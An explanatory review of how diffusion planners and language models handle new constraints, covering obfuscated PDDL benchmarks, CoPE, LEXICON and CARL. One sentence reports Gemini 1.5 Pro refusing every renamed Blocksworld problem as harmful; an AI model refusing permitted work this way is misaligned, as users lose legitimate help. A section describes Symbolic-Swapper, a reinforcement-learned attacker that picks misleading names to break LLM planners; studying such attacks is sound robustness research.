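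MOSAIC also penalises trajectories unlike the training data. Bodmer and colleagues tested this penalty in mazes where the network had learned the walls only from training, and the cost function described only the new obstacles. The network succeeded 13.8% of the time without steering and 4.4% with gradient steering, which pushed more paths into the walls. MOSAIC succeeded 80.7% of the time. Without the penalty, its success rate fell to 67.2% and wall collisions rose from 4% to 23%. Another sampling method succeeded more often, at 90.9%, but only 56% of its solutions were distinct.

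The team also ran 150 simulated robot-arm trials per condition. On arm movements around unfamiliar obstacles, MOSAIC raised the success rate from 46.7% to 86.7%. When the arm also held a tool absent from training, the rate rose from 44.0% to 79.3%. In another task, two arms whose networks had been trained separately had to carry a box together. The networks never succeeded without steering, while MOSAIC succeeded in 78.7% of trials and the next best method in 42.7%. This is good evidence that a frozen network can work within new physical limits when a program can score its plans accurately.

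### What a safety guarantee covers

Giaretta and colleagues prove that DiRecT's finished plan satisfies the constraint if its last optimisation step has a solution. The proof is short because that step allows only trajectories that satisfy the constraint. In practice, a solver must also find a solution. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the plan reaches the goal, and a plan to stay put may satisfy the constraint.

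A robot can also drift from its planned path and hit an obstacle that the plan avoided. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) criticises SafeDiffuser and similar methods because their mathematical conditions keep the trajectory safe from one noise-removal step to the next, but do not formally guarantee that the robot's motion is safe over time. *PC-Diffuser* instead applies the safety conditions to the motion the robot will carry out, while trying to stay close to the original plan. Any such guarantee still depends on an accurate description of the robot and the obstacle.

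### When every learned path goes left

Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side. Its network has learned to go left with probability 0.98 and right with probability 0.02, and a new rule forbids going left. If h is 0 for left and 1 for right, the products are 0.98 × 0 = 0 and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives going right a probability of 1.

The planner can find such a path simply by generating trajectories and discarding the forbidden ones. The chance that 100 independent samples include at least one path to the right is

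1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

With 64 samples, the size of MOSAIC's first batch for robot arms, the chance of drawing at least one right-hand candidate is about 73%. Reaching 99% takes 228 samples. Finding a rare alternative therefore takes more computing time, but the network can already generate it. A planner may, however, discard the few right-hand candidates early, while they are still too noisy to score reliably.

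If the network never goes right, its probability of going left is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, which is multiplied by 0, and its probability of going right is 0, which is multiplied by 1. Both products are zero, so they can't be rescaled, and drawing a million samples would not help. MolmoBot would have much the same problem if a rule forbade lifting the pill bottle.

The limit for a real network depends on what it can generate, which may be more than the recordings show. The noise gives almost any trajectory a tiny probability, and a network may join familiar pieces into a path that no recording contains, as Diffuser did with its V shapes. But if the network generates a path to the right once in a million samples, a batch of 100 will include one only about 0.01% of the time. Gradient steering might still push a trajectory to the right, but the network would have little basis for making the rest of the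 movement work. MOSAIC's penalty for unfamiliar trajectories would also count against the new path.

*BayesFP* (2026) includes two robot tasks that differ in whether the demonstrations already show a way to satisfy the new constraint. In one, ten demonstrations put a toy in the left mug and ten in the right, and the new constraint forbids the area around the left mug. The planner only has to use the movements it learned for the right mug. In the other, 20 demonstrations carry the toy along an unobstructed path, and the experimenters then place a mug in the way. No demonstration shows how to avoid an obstacle, so the planner has to adapt a movement it learned. The learned distribution may allow a small change to the path, but it may not allow a different type of movement.

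In *From Noise to Control*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do each task in several ways and to represent each way with a numerical code, so that similar movements had similar codes. After training, they added barriers or removed handles, which left either one learned way usable or none. Across four simulated tasks, the method averaged 93% success with one usable way and 90% with none, compared with 25% and 15% for an ordinary diffusion policy.

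Every altered scene came with one new successful demonstration, so these results do not show that a planner can invent a movement from the constraint alone. The method adjusted the code to match the demonstration and left the network's weights unchanged. In the scenes where none of the learned ways of doing the task were usable, starting from the code for the demonstration gave 98% success at closing a drawer and 62% at picking up a cup before any adjustment. Starting from a random code gave 2.5% and 53% even after 100 adjustment steps. Zhang and colleagues state that all the other methods fail in these scenes, but one of them, VQ-BeT, averaged 62% when it received waypoints from the same demonstration. They expect their method to work only within or near the range of behaviour it has learned.

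A demonstration can supply the missing behaviour, and so can a model of the robot's physics. The planner in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) also turns noise into trajectories, but it calculates each refinement from known equations of motion and a cost function instead of learning from recorded trajectories. It could find the path to the right of the pillar even if no robot had ever taken it, provided the equations are accurate and the search samples that side.

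## Planning problems with every name replaced

Unlike diffusion planners, which receive a new constraint as a formula, language models usually receive one in words. Their training text also includes a great deal about planning, so a correct plan may come from the stated rules or from similar problems in that text. Replacing a problem's names with arbitrary strings, known as obfuscation, helps distinguish between these explanations.

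### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard test in planning research. A robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, holding one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another or unstack one from another. In PDDL, the unstacking action and a small problem look like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
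  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))

(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4)
(:init (on b1 b4) (on b4 b2) (ontable b2) (ontable b3)
       (clear b1) (clear b3) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on b2 b1) (on b4 b3)))
```

The hand can unstack x from y if x is on y, x is clear (nothing is on top of it) and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, y is clear, and the three starting conditions are false. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-block problem as the worked example in its prompts. The shortest plan for this problem has six actions: unstack b1 from b4, put b1 down, unstack b4 from b2, stack b4 on b3, pick up b2 and stack b2 on b1.

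Here are the same action and problem with arbitrary names:

```
(:action qev
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (dlu ?x ?y) (wop ?x) (zam))
  :effect (and (fij ?x) (wop ?y)
               (not (dlu ?x ?y)) (not (wop ?x)) (not (zam))))

(:objects k7 r2 m9 t4)
(:init (dlu k7 t4) (dlu t4 r2) (hib r2) (hib m9)
       (wop k7) (wop m9) (zam))
(:goal (and (dlu r2 k7) (dlu t4 m9)))
```

The plan now begins with (qev k7 t4).

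A conventional planner, also called a classical or symbolic planner, stores the current state as a set of facts. It checks whether the set contains the facts an action requires, then applies the action by removing some facts and adding others. These steps only require checking whether two strings are identical. Let f replace each old name with a new one, never giving two things the same name. An action a is possible in state s exactly when f(a) is possible in f(s), and if a leads to s′, then f(a) leads to f(s′). Applying this to each action in turn shows that a plan solves the original problem exactly when its translation solves the renamed one. Both problems have the same number of states and equally long shortest plans. At most, the new names might change the order in which a program tries equally promising actions.

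A language model has also learned which words tend to follow which. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, give the example of text about picking up an object, which usually goes on to mention holding it. In ordinary Blocksworld, a model can rely on that pattern without using the action's stated effects, but it has to use those effects when the names are arbitrary, unless it recognises the puzzle.

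### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests for language models. In its initial experiments, GPT-4 and InstructGPT did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT solved a single problem with five blocks. The models' correct plans had at most eight steps, though they wrote plans of up to 18.

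The most widely used part of PlanBench has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld has another 600 with the same structure but different names. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported results for ten models from four companies. Without a worked example, the strongest model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. With an example, the best score on Mystery Blocksworld was GPT-4's 4.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every renamed problem, stating that answering would be harmful, so the new names affected its output for reasons unrelated to planning.

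In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues explained in the prompt how to translate the renamed problems back into ordinary Blocksworld. A model that can translate and can solve the ordinary version should do nearly as well on both. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems but only 10% of the renamed ones, even with these instructions. Not knowing what the names stood for therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4's difficulty.

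Scores rose in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the Mystery names might have been in its training data, so they made a new version that used random strings as names. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. The new version also stated the problems in a different format, so the extra drop may not come entirely from the names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap in a second domain with more possible actions at each step, where o1-preview solved 94% of ordinary problems and 52% of obfuscated ones.

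These scores were for short plans. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps. A planner should also be able to tell when a constraint leaves no valid plan. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by making 100 of the small problems impossible, adding a condition that conflicted with the rest of the goal. The model identified 27% of the impossible problems and wrote a full plan for 54%. With random names, it identified 16% and also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

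A conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and 111 seconds on one with random names. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

### New tasks from a planning competition

Later models did well on far larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated in 2026 with newer models) uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where research groups enter their planning programs. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the elevator domain Miconic, and Childsnack, in which a kitchen serves sandwiches to children with allergies. The researchers generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, using the competition's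 size ranges. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of their plans exceed 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a planning program. An automatic validator called VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planners each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

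| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 100% |
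| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more ordinary tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, but three fewer when the names were random. Within the GPT family, the number of solved tasks rose from 0 to 20 to 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training specifically for reasoning probably explains most of the last increase. GPT-4.1 still failed every task with random names, whereas GPT-5 solved 152.

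Models that solved more tasks with ordinary names sometimes lost more when the names were replaced. GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary names but only 10 more with random names. The reason can't be determined because the models' training differs in too many undisclosed ways.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution, because each model tried each task only once. In Spanner, a domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 tasks with ordinary names and 41 with random names. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Random names give a model no extra help, so chance probably accounts for much of these increases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu is therefore weak evidence that it is the better planner, though it clearly performs in the same range.

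Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu on ordinary names also depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 21 more tasks in Childsnack and 15 more in Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. It solved 15 fewer in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, and nine fewer in Miconic. The models could still produce very long plans. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where a single wrong action would probably have ruined it.

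Language models still need far more computing resources than the planners, which ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate, without giving a measured figure, that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). This extra computation made up for part of what the model lost when the names were replaced, so its 231 solved tasks understate how much the familiar names had been helping.

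### Recognising a domain in disguise

The 360 tasks were new, but researchers have published on domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban for years. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in the reasoning text that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced on obfuscated tasks. In four domains, the model consistently identified the puzzle from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid and objects that an agent can push. The reasoning text for the other four domains contained no such identifications.

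| Domain | Recognised in disguise | Ordinary names (of 45) | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 | −1 |

A model that recognises a domain could use a known method to solve it. In ordinary Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often follows the textbook strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch, which works for any number of blocks. But in the four domains that Gemini didn't recognise after obfuscation, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks than with the original names. The total fell from 141 to 134 across these domains and from 104 to 97 across the recognised ones, a loss of seven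 in both groups. If the obfuscated score depended mainly on recalling known methods, it should have fallen sharply in the unrecognised domains. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's planning ability isn't reducible to recalling known domains, and these numbers support that conclusion.

However, Bohnet and colleagues point out that Google's public interface shows only a high-level summary of a Gemini model's reasoning. The model could have recognised Miconic without the summary mentioning it, or drawn on what it had learned about elevator problems without ever naming them. All eight domains had been public since the 2023 competition, so a domain the model didn't recognise could still have been in its training data. A cleaner test would compare domains invented after the model's training ended with their renamed versions.

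### Replacing the names a few at a time

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) seems at first to contradict the Gemini result. It tested a model on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing different shares of the names of actions and relations. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems (27) with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% (16) with all. It never declined to answer, so the whole loss came from malformed or impossible actions.

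Using the same problems at every level is a strength of this design, because renaming can't make a problem structurally harder. Debnath and colleagues also examined how to measure structural difficulty directly. A decades-old formula estimates the distance to a goal as if actions never undid anything. In three domains, it ranked problems almost in order of the length of their shortest plans, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). The formula uses the actions' conditions and effects but not the meanings of the names, so its value stays the same after renaming, while the model's success rate drops.

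The two studies differ in almost everything else:

| | Debnath and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 2.5-72B | Seven models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Blocksworld sizes | 2 to 8 blocks | 5 to 477 blocks |
| Plan lengths in Blocksworld | Shortest plans of up to 10 steps | Up to 1,194 steps (planner's solution) |
| Output allowed | 2,048 tokens | Provider's default |
| Fall in solved tasks after full renaming | 41% | 6% to 100% |

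Qwen 2.5-72B is a 2024 language model without a separate reasoning stage. The prompt told it to think step by step but output only the final plan, so a model that followed this instruction would have had nowhere to write down how the state changed after each action. Reasoning models track these changes before they begin their answer. Debnath and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the strongest commercial models, though they open with a 2023 finding that such models solve under 3% of standard problems, a figure the newer results have exceeded.

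Both papers find that models plan better with meaningful names, and Qwen's 41% loss matches DeepSeek-R1's in the competition tasks. The papers conflict only if someone applies Debnath and colleagues' figure to language models in general.

The size of Qwen's loss is also uncertain. With 40 problems, the 95% intervals run from 52 to 80% before renaming and from 26 to 55% after. In a separate comparison on other samples of 40, the same model solved 30% of ordinary problems and 35% of renamed ones, which Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain. Those samples contained different problems, so the progressive experiment is better evidence about renaming. But the model's score on ordinary Blocksworld varied from 30 to 67.5% between samples, more than the effect of the new names.

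### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings carry no meaning, whereas a name can also suggest the wrong one. If the action that puts a block down were called "lift", a model would have to follow the stated effects against everything it has learned about the word. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to find names that do the most damage. It works as follows:

1. Symbolic-Swapper proposes several complete sets of new names for a domain. Each name must be a single string without spaces.
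2. A program inserts each set into a planning problem, leaving the rest of the description unchanged, and gives it to the target model.
3. An automatic checker tests the target model's plan. Symbolic-Swapper earns its main reward when the plan fails, plus a smaller one for names far in meaning from the originals.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the more damaging sets of names more likely, and the process repeats.

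A second model sometimes reads the target's failed reasoning and writes advice for the next round. Obadinma and Zhu report that the resulting names can reduce planning success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks, and that they also hinder models with other architectures. The affected models reasoned worse even though they showed some understanding of the renamed domain.

This is a worst case, because training selected names that cause failures. It is consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop in score with random strings, but it shows that a good score on random strings doesn't prove that names no longer matter. The same problems are no harder for a symbolic planner, which treats "lift" like any other string.

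### Shortest plans

A validator accepts any plan that reaches the goal, even one with unnecessary steps. A constraint can also limit the number of steps, written C(plan) ≤ d, where C here counts actions. The problem is then solvable only if d is at least the length of the shortest plan.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, designed Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans they could calculate by hand. The goal is always to build one tower from certain target blocks, and in the main problem sets each target comes from a different starting tower. If depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and there are n targets, the shortest plan has

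2 × Σ depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

actions. Every covering block takes two actions to unstack and put down, and every target except the bottom one takes two to pick up and stack. In the easiest problem that scaled every dimension together, the goal was to put b3 on b16, with seven blocks on top of b3 and three on b16. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

The researchers also rewrote each problem as an abstract graph. Blocks became nodes, the table became a root node, and unstacking became detaching a leaf. These words still have meaning, unlike random strings, so this version tests whether a model needs to recognize the problem as Blocksworld, not whether it can plan without meaningful names. Gemini 3 Pro received each version with one solved example.

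| What increases | Problems | Valid, Blocksworld | Valid, graph version | Valid, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of target blocks | 43 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Height of towers | 48 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| All dimensions together | 33 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 124 | 43 | 41 | 14 |

The new description barely changed the number of valid plans, which was 43 in Blocksworld and 41 in the graph version. The plan was as short as possible in 38 of the Blocksworld cases and 33 of the graph cases. Bohnet and colleagues say the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", which is fair for the plans that worked, but about two-thirds of its attempts failed. The problem sets deliberately include extreme sizes, such as towers of nearly 1,000 blocks, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model would fail on ordinary problems.

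The comparison with LAMA puts the planner at a greater disadvantage than the one by Corrêa and colleagues, because LAMA had 60 seconds per problem instead of 30 minutes. The problems also suit a simple routine. Each starting tower contains only one target, so a planner can dig out the targets one at a time without weighing one against another. In every problem set, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which is consistent with working through such a routine step by step.

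When each tower contained two targets, which the model had to use at different points in the new tower, it found valid plans for 18 of 50 problems. Only five of these plans were as short as possible, and the others were typically 25 to 35% longer. The model seems to have resorted to moving everything to the table first. That follows the rules, but a tight limit on the number of actions would have ruled out most of these plans.

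### What renaming leaves unchanged

An obfuscated problem still lists every action, with everything it requires and changes. Only the vocabulary is absent from the training data. Unlike the flood example, the problem includes every fact the planner needs, so a model that reads it carefully and has enough space to work through it can, in principle, always find the answer.

Renaming adds no constraint, so a model could solve the original and renamed versions by the same method, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done so in the domains it recognised. The test therefore measures how much a model depends on familiar words, but not whether it would notice an unstated rule or change its approach when a stated rule forbids its usual method.

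Being able to plan without familiar words is still useful for working with constraints. A factory might describe its equipment in internal codes and forbid operation zam while valve k7 is open. A model that can plan only with ordinary words would struggle with even a simple rule like this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that a strong reasoning model could handle the codes, provided they are meaningless and not misleading.

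Recognising a familiar problem could put a model at a disadvantage when the rules are new. It does no harm in these experiments because the disguised Sokoban has the same rules as ordinary Sokoban, so a remembered method still works. If the rules were changed so that the agent could push each box only twice, a model that recognised Sokoban might apply the usual method and break the new limit, while a model that saw only an unfamiliar list of actions would have to read them.

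## Familiar planning tasks with one added rule

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule to each planning problem without changing its vocabulary, unlike the renaming tests, which changed only the vocabulary. Its benchmark, CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), takes tasks that strong language models handle well and adds one sentence to each, averaging about 16 words. The main finding is that this sentence roughly halves performance. The prompt states the full rule before planning starts, whereas in AdaPlanBench, a benchmark of household tasks, a model learns of a constraint only by breaking it. Huang and colleagues presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

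### Four categories of constraint

CoPE uses Blocksworld problems with 2 to 15 blocks and CoinCollector, in which a player moves through a house of 3 to 11 rooms to pick up a coin. The researchers wrote 100 constraints for each domain, along with the PDDL that a validator needs to check them. They illustrate their four categories with a problem in which a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to reverse the red and blue blocks.

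| Category | Example | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 4 |
| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | 2 |
| Goal | All three blocks should end on the table | 2 |
| Action | After moving the red block, move the yellow block immediately | 6 |
| State | No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

The initial and goal sentences are closer to corrections than to limits. They invalidate the old plan, but in these examples the new one is shorter. Some of the other rules don't rule out every shortest plan. One published example forbids stacking block1 on block2, but a plan can put block1 on the table instead and still solve the problem in ten actions, the minimum. A model that ignored this rule could still pass, so not every success in CoPE is evidence of planning around a constraint.

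### One rule, two methods

In one CoinCollector problem, the player starts in the kitchen. The coin is in the pantry to the east, and the corridor is to the west. The obvious plan is to go east and take the coin. Huang and colleagues add the rule "You must visit the corridor before the pantry." The player now has to go west to the corridor, then east twice to the pantry, and take the coin.

A language model acting as a planner writes this list of actions itself. If it ignores the rule, it writes the old two-action plan, which collects the coin but fails validation. It can also follow the new rule but break an old one, for example by going straight from the corridor to the pantry when no door connects them.

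A language model acting as a formalizer translates the problem into a formal language, and a conventional solver finds the plan. This separates interpreting the language from solving the problem, as *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out. To express the corridor rule in PDDL, the model has to invent a fact that records whether the player has been in the corridor. A correct version of the move action, slightly simplified from the benchmark's own, looks like this:

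```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room ?dir - direction)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (connected ?from ?to ?dir)
                     (or (not (next-room ?to)) (visited-room)))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (when (must-visit-before-next ?to) (visited-room))))
```

The problem file labels the pantry `next-room` and the corridor `must-visit-before-next`. The last line of the precondition keeps the player out of the pantry until `visited-room` is true, and the last line of the effect makes it true when the player enters the corridor. If the model leaves out the new precondition, the solver returns the old two-action plan. If it leaves out the new effect, the player can never enter the pantry and the solver finds no plan. In both cases the solver works correctly, but the PDDL describes the wrong problem. Huang and colleagues list missing or incorrect predicates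 (the facts a PDDL file can express) among the most common errors in syntactically correct PDDL.

They also tried three other formal languages. PDDL3 adds a section for constraints to PDDL. SMT, written here as Python code for the Z3 solver, describes a problem as logical conditions that must all hold. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states, and can express the corridor rule as `(!pantry) U corridor`, meaning "not in the pantry until in the corridor".

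### Scores with and without the rule

The table shows the percentage of valid plans, first without and then with the added sentence, for five of the seven model settings. "Direct" means the model wrote the PDDL in one go. "Edited" means it first wrote PDDL for the ordinary task and then changed it to include the rule.

| Model | Blocksworld: planner | PDDL, direct | PDDL, edited | CoinCollector: planner | PDDL, direct | PDDL, edited |
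|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 97 → 74 | 93 → 57 | 90 → 52 | 88 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 75 → 42 | 89 → 49 | 65 → 26 | 62 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 → 48 | 65 → 39 | 66 → 37 | 84 → 48 | 52 → 23 | 58 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 → 8 | 69 → 21 | 60 → 25 | 76 → 38 | 68 → 30 | 76 → 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 27 → 14 | 96 → 52 | 45 → 20 | 50 → 18 |

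"Halves" is a fair summary of these results, although Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, usually lost closer to 40% of its successes. A few scores did not fall, although Huang and colleagues claim that all of them did. Qwen3-32B stayed at 16% in one condition, and a few scores that had been near zero rose slightly, perhaps because some of the added sentences make a problem easier.

Planners generally scored higher than formalizers, with or without the rule. The two main exceptions were both on Blocksworld. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking did better as a formalizer in every condition, and with the rule it scored 25% as a formalizer after editing, compared with 8% as a planner. Editing raised Gemini's formalizer score with the rule to 74%, compared with 59% as a planner. Editing helped the other models less consistently.

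Using a language designed for constraints didn't help much. The models generally did worse with PDDL3 than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors, and Huang and colleagues suspect that PDDL3 is rarer in training text. With LTL, DeepSeek-R1's score on CoinCollector fell from 100% to 44%, even though the prompt included a template for rules of the form "visit A before B".

The results by category are less clear. Huang and colleagues expected initial and goal constraints to be easiest in PDDL because they require only small edits. They also expected state constraints to suit PDDL3 and SMT. They describe the support for these expectations as non-decisive. PDDL3 did worst on state constraints, which its extra section should have made easier. In LTL, Gemini and the DeepSeek models did worse on state constraints than on action constraints. Each domain has 100 problems split across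 four categories, so small differences between categories would mean little.

### Adding more rules automatically

CoPE adds one handwritten sentence to each problem. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, built a program that can add ten or more. Its rules can require a condition to hold always, at some point, or during at most one unbroken stretch, or can require one condition to hold before or after another. The program covers five environments and works as follows:

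1. It generates an ordinary problem, and a conventional planner finds a shortest plan.
2. It assembles a rule from randomly chosen facts, rejecting unsuitable ones. For an "always" rule, it rejects facts that are false at the start, since the rule would be impossible, and facts that hold throughout the shortest plan, since the rule might change nothing.
3. It discards the rule if it contradicts an earlier one or makes one redundant.
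4. It rewrites the problem so that the rules become part of the actions, as in the corridor example. The planner solves this version, which proves that a valid plan exists and gives its minimum length.
5. It translates the problem and rules into English from templates.

In one example, an agent needs four actions to reach a red ball in a house with locked doors. Three added rules require the green door to stay locked, the agent to be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 at that point or later. The shortest plan that follows them has 14 actions. OpenAI's o3 produced a plan in which the agent picks up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced one in which the agent drops the box in front of a door, where there is no space for it. DeepSeek-R1's plan did not follow the rule about the box.

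Mantenoglou and colleagues asked the models for the shortest valid plan. On Blocksworld, o3 found it for this share of problems:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Valid but longer plans don't count in this table, but at ten constraints most models failed to find a valid plan of any length for most problems. Models without a reasoning stage never found a shortest plan when there was more than one constraint.

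### Harder problems or poor generalisation

An added rule can lower a model's score by making the problem harder, for instance by lengthening the shortest plan. The model may also struggle because the rule departs from the version of the task it knows, even if it can solve equally hard problems in that version. A drop in score alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Debnath and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models generalised poorly both to larger problems and to structurally different ones.

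The results from Mantenoglou and colleagues don't separate them either, because their program is designed to choose rules that make plans longer. In the red-ball example, two of the three failures were mistakes a model could make in any long plan. Formalizers also do worse on larger problems, even with no added rule. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the share of outputs that a planner could solve fell from about 13% to 9% as the number of objects rose from 10 to 40. When the model received feedback from the planner, the share at 40 objects was about 42%.

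CoPE provides better evidence because Huang and colleagues also tested larger and renamed versions of Blocksworld. As a planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of small problems and 97% of 50-block problems without an added rule. With a rule, it solved 59% of small problems, a drop that a few extra actions are therefore unlikely to explain. It solved 42% of 50-block problems with a rule.

The formalizer results support the same conclusion. The solver does the searching, so a longer plan should have little effect on a formalizer's performance. Yet adding the rule to ordinary Blocksworld lowered Gemini's score by 37 percentage points when it wrote the PDDL directly and by 39 when it wrote the plan itself. Most of the formalizer's loss must come from errors in interpreting or encoding the rule.

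In the renamed problems, arbitrary names reduced the accuracy of Gemini's direct PDDL only when the model had to add a rule to the description. Without a rule, the PDDL was correct for 97% of ordinary problems and 100% of renamed ones. With a rule, it was correct for 60% of ordinary problems and 31% of renamed ones. The rules themselves may explain part of that gap, because a rule about the height of a stack relies on knowing what a stack is, and the renamed version may not convey that.

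These comparisons suggest that the added rule causes trouble beyond making plans longer, but they don't rule out other kinds of difficulty. The textbook routine of moving every block to the table first works for any number of blocks, but a rule that forbids part of it forces the model to search for a plan. CoPE also contains some problems with no solution, and it scores models by the percentage of plans that pass the validator, so it has no obvious way to credit a model for recognising that no plan exists. Some sentences are also ambiguous. In the example with the yellow block, picking it up and putting it straight back counts as moving it, which not every reader would assume. A human baseline would show how much of the drop in performance comes from wording like this.

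A good control would use the rewriting step from Mantenoglou and colleagues to present the same problem in two ways that allow exactly the same plans. One version would describe the ordinary task and add the rule as a separate sentence. The other would build the rule into the conditions of the actions, so that nothing in the text marks it as an exception. Equal scores would suggest that the problems are just harder, while a lower score with the separate sentence would suggest that the model has trouble amending a task it knows. A third version should add a sentence that doesn't restrict the plan, to measure the effect of extra text, because the first two would differ in length.

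### Rewarding a model for responding to constraints

Training might make models pay more attention to rules. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, use reinforcement learning with a bonus for output that depends on the constraints. For each training problem x, they prepare a copy with the constraints removed, written x∖C. When the model produces a plan y, its reward is

R = R_task + α × KL[π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x∖C)]

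R_task is 1 if the plan is valid and 0 otherwise. π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is 0 if removing the constraints doesn't change the model's probabilities. The weight α was 0.001 in the main experiments.

Suppose that without the corridor rule, a model gives the short plan a probability of 0.9 and the long plan 0.1. With the rule, these become 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is then

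0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75

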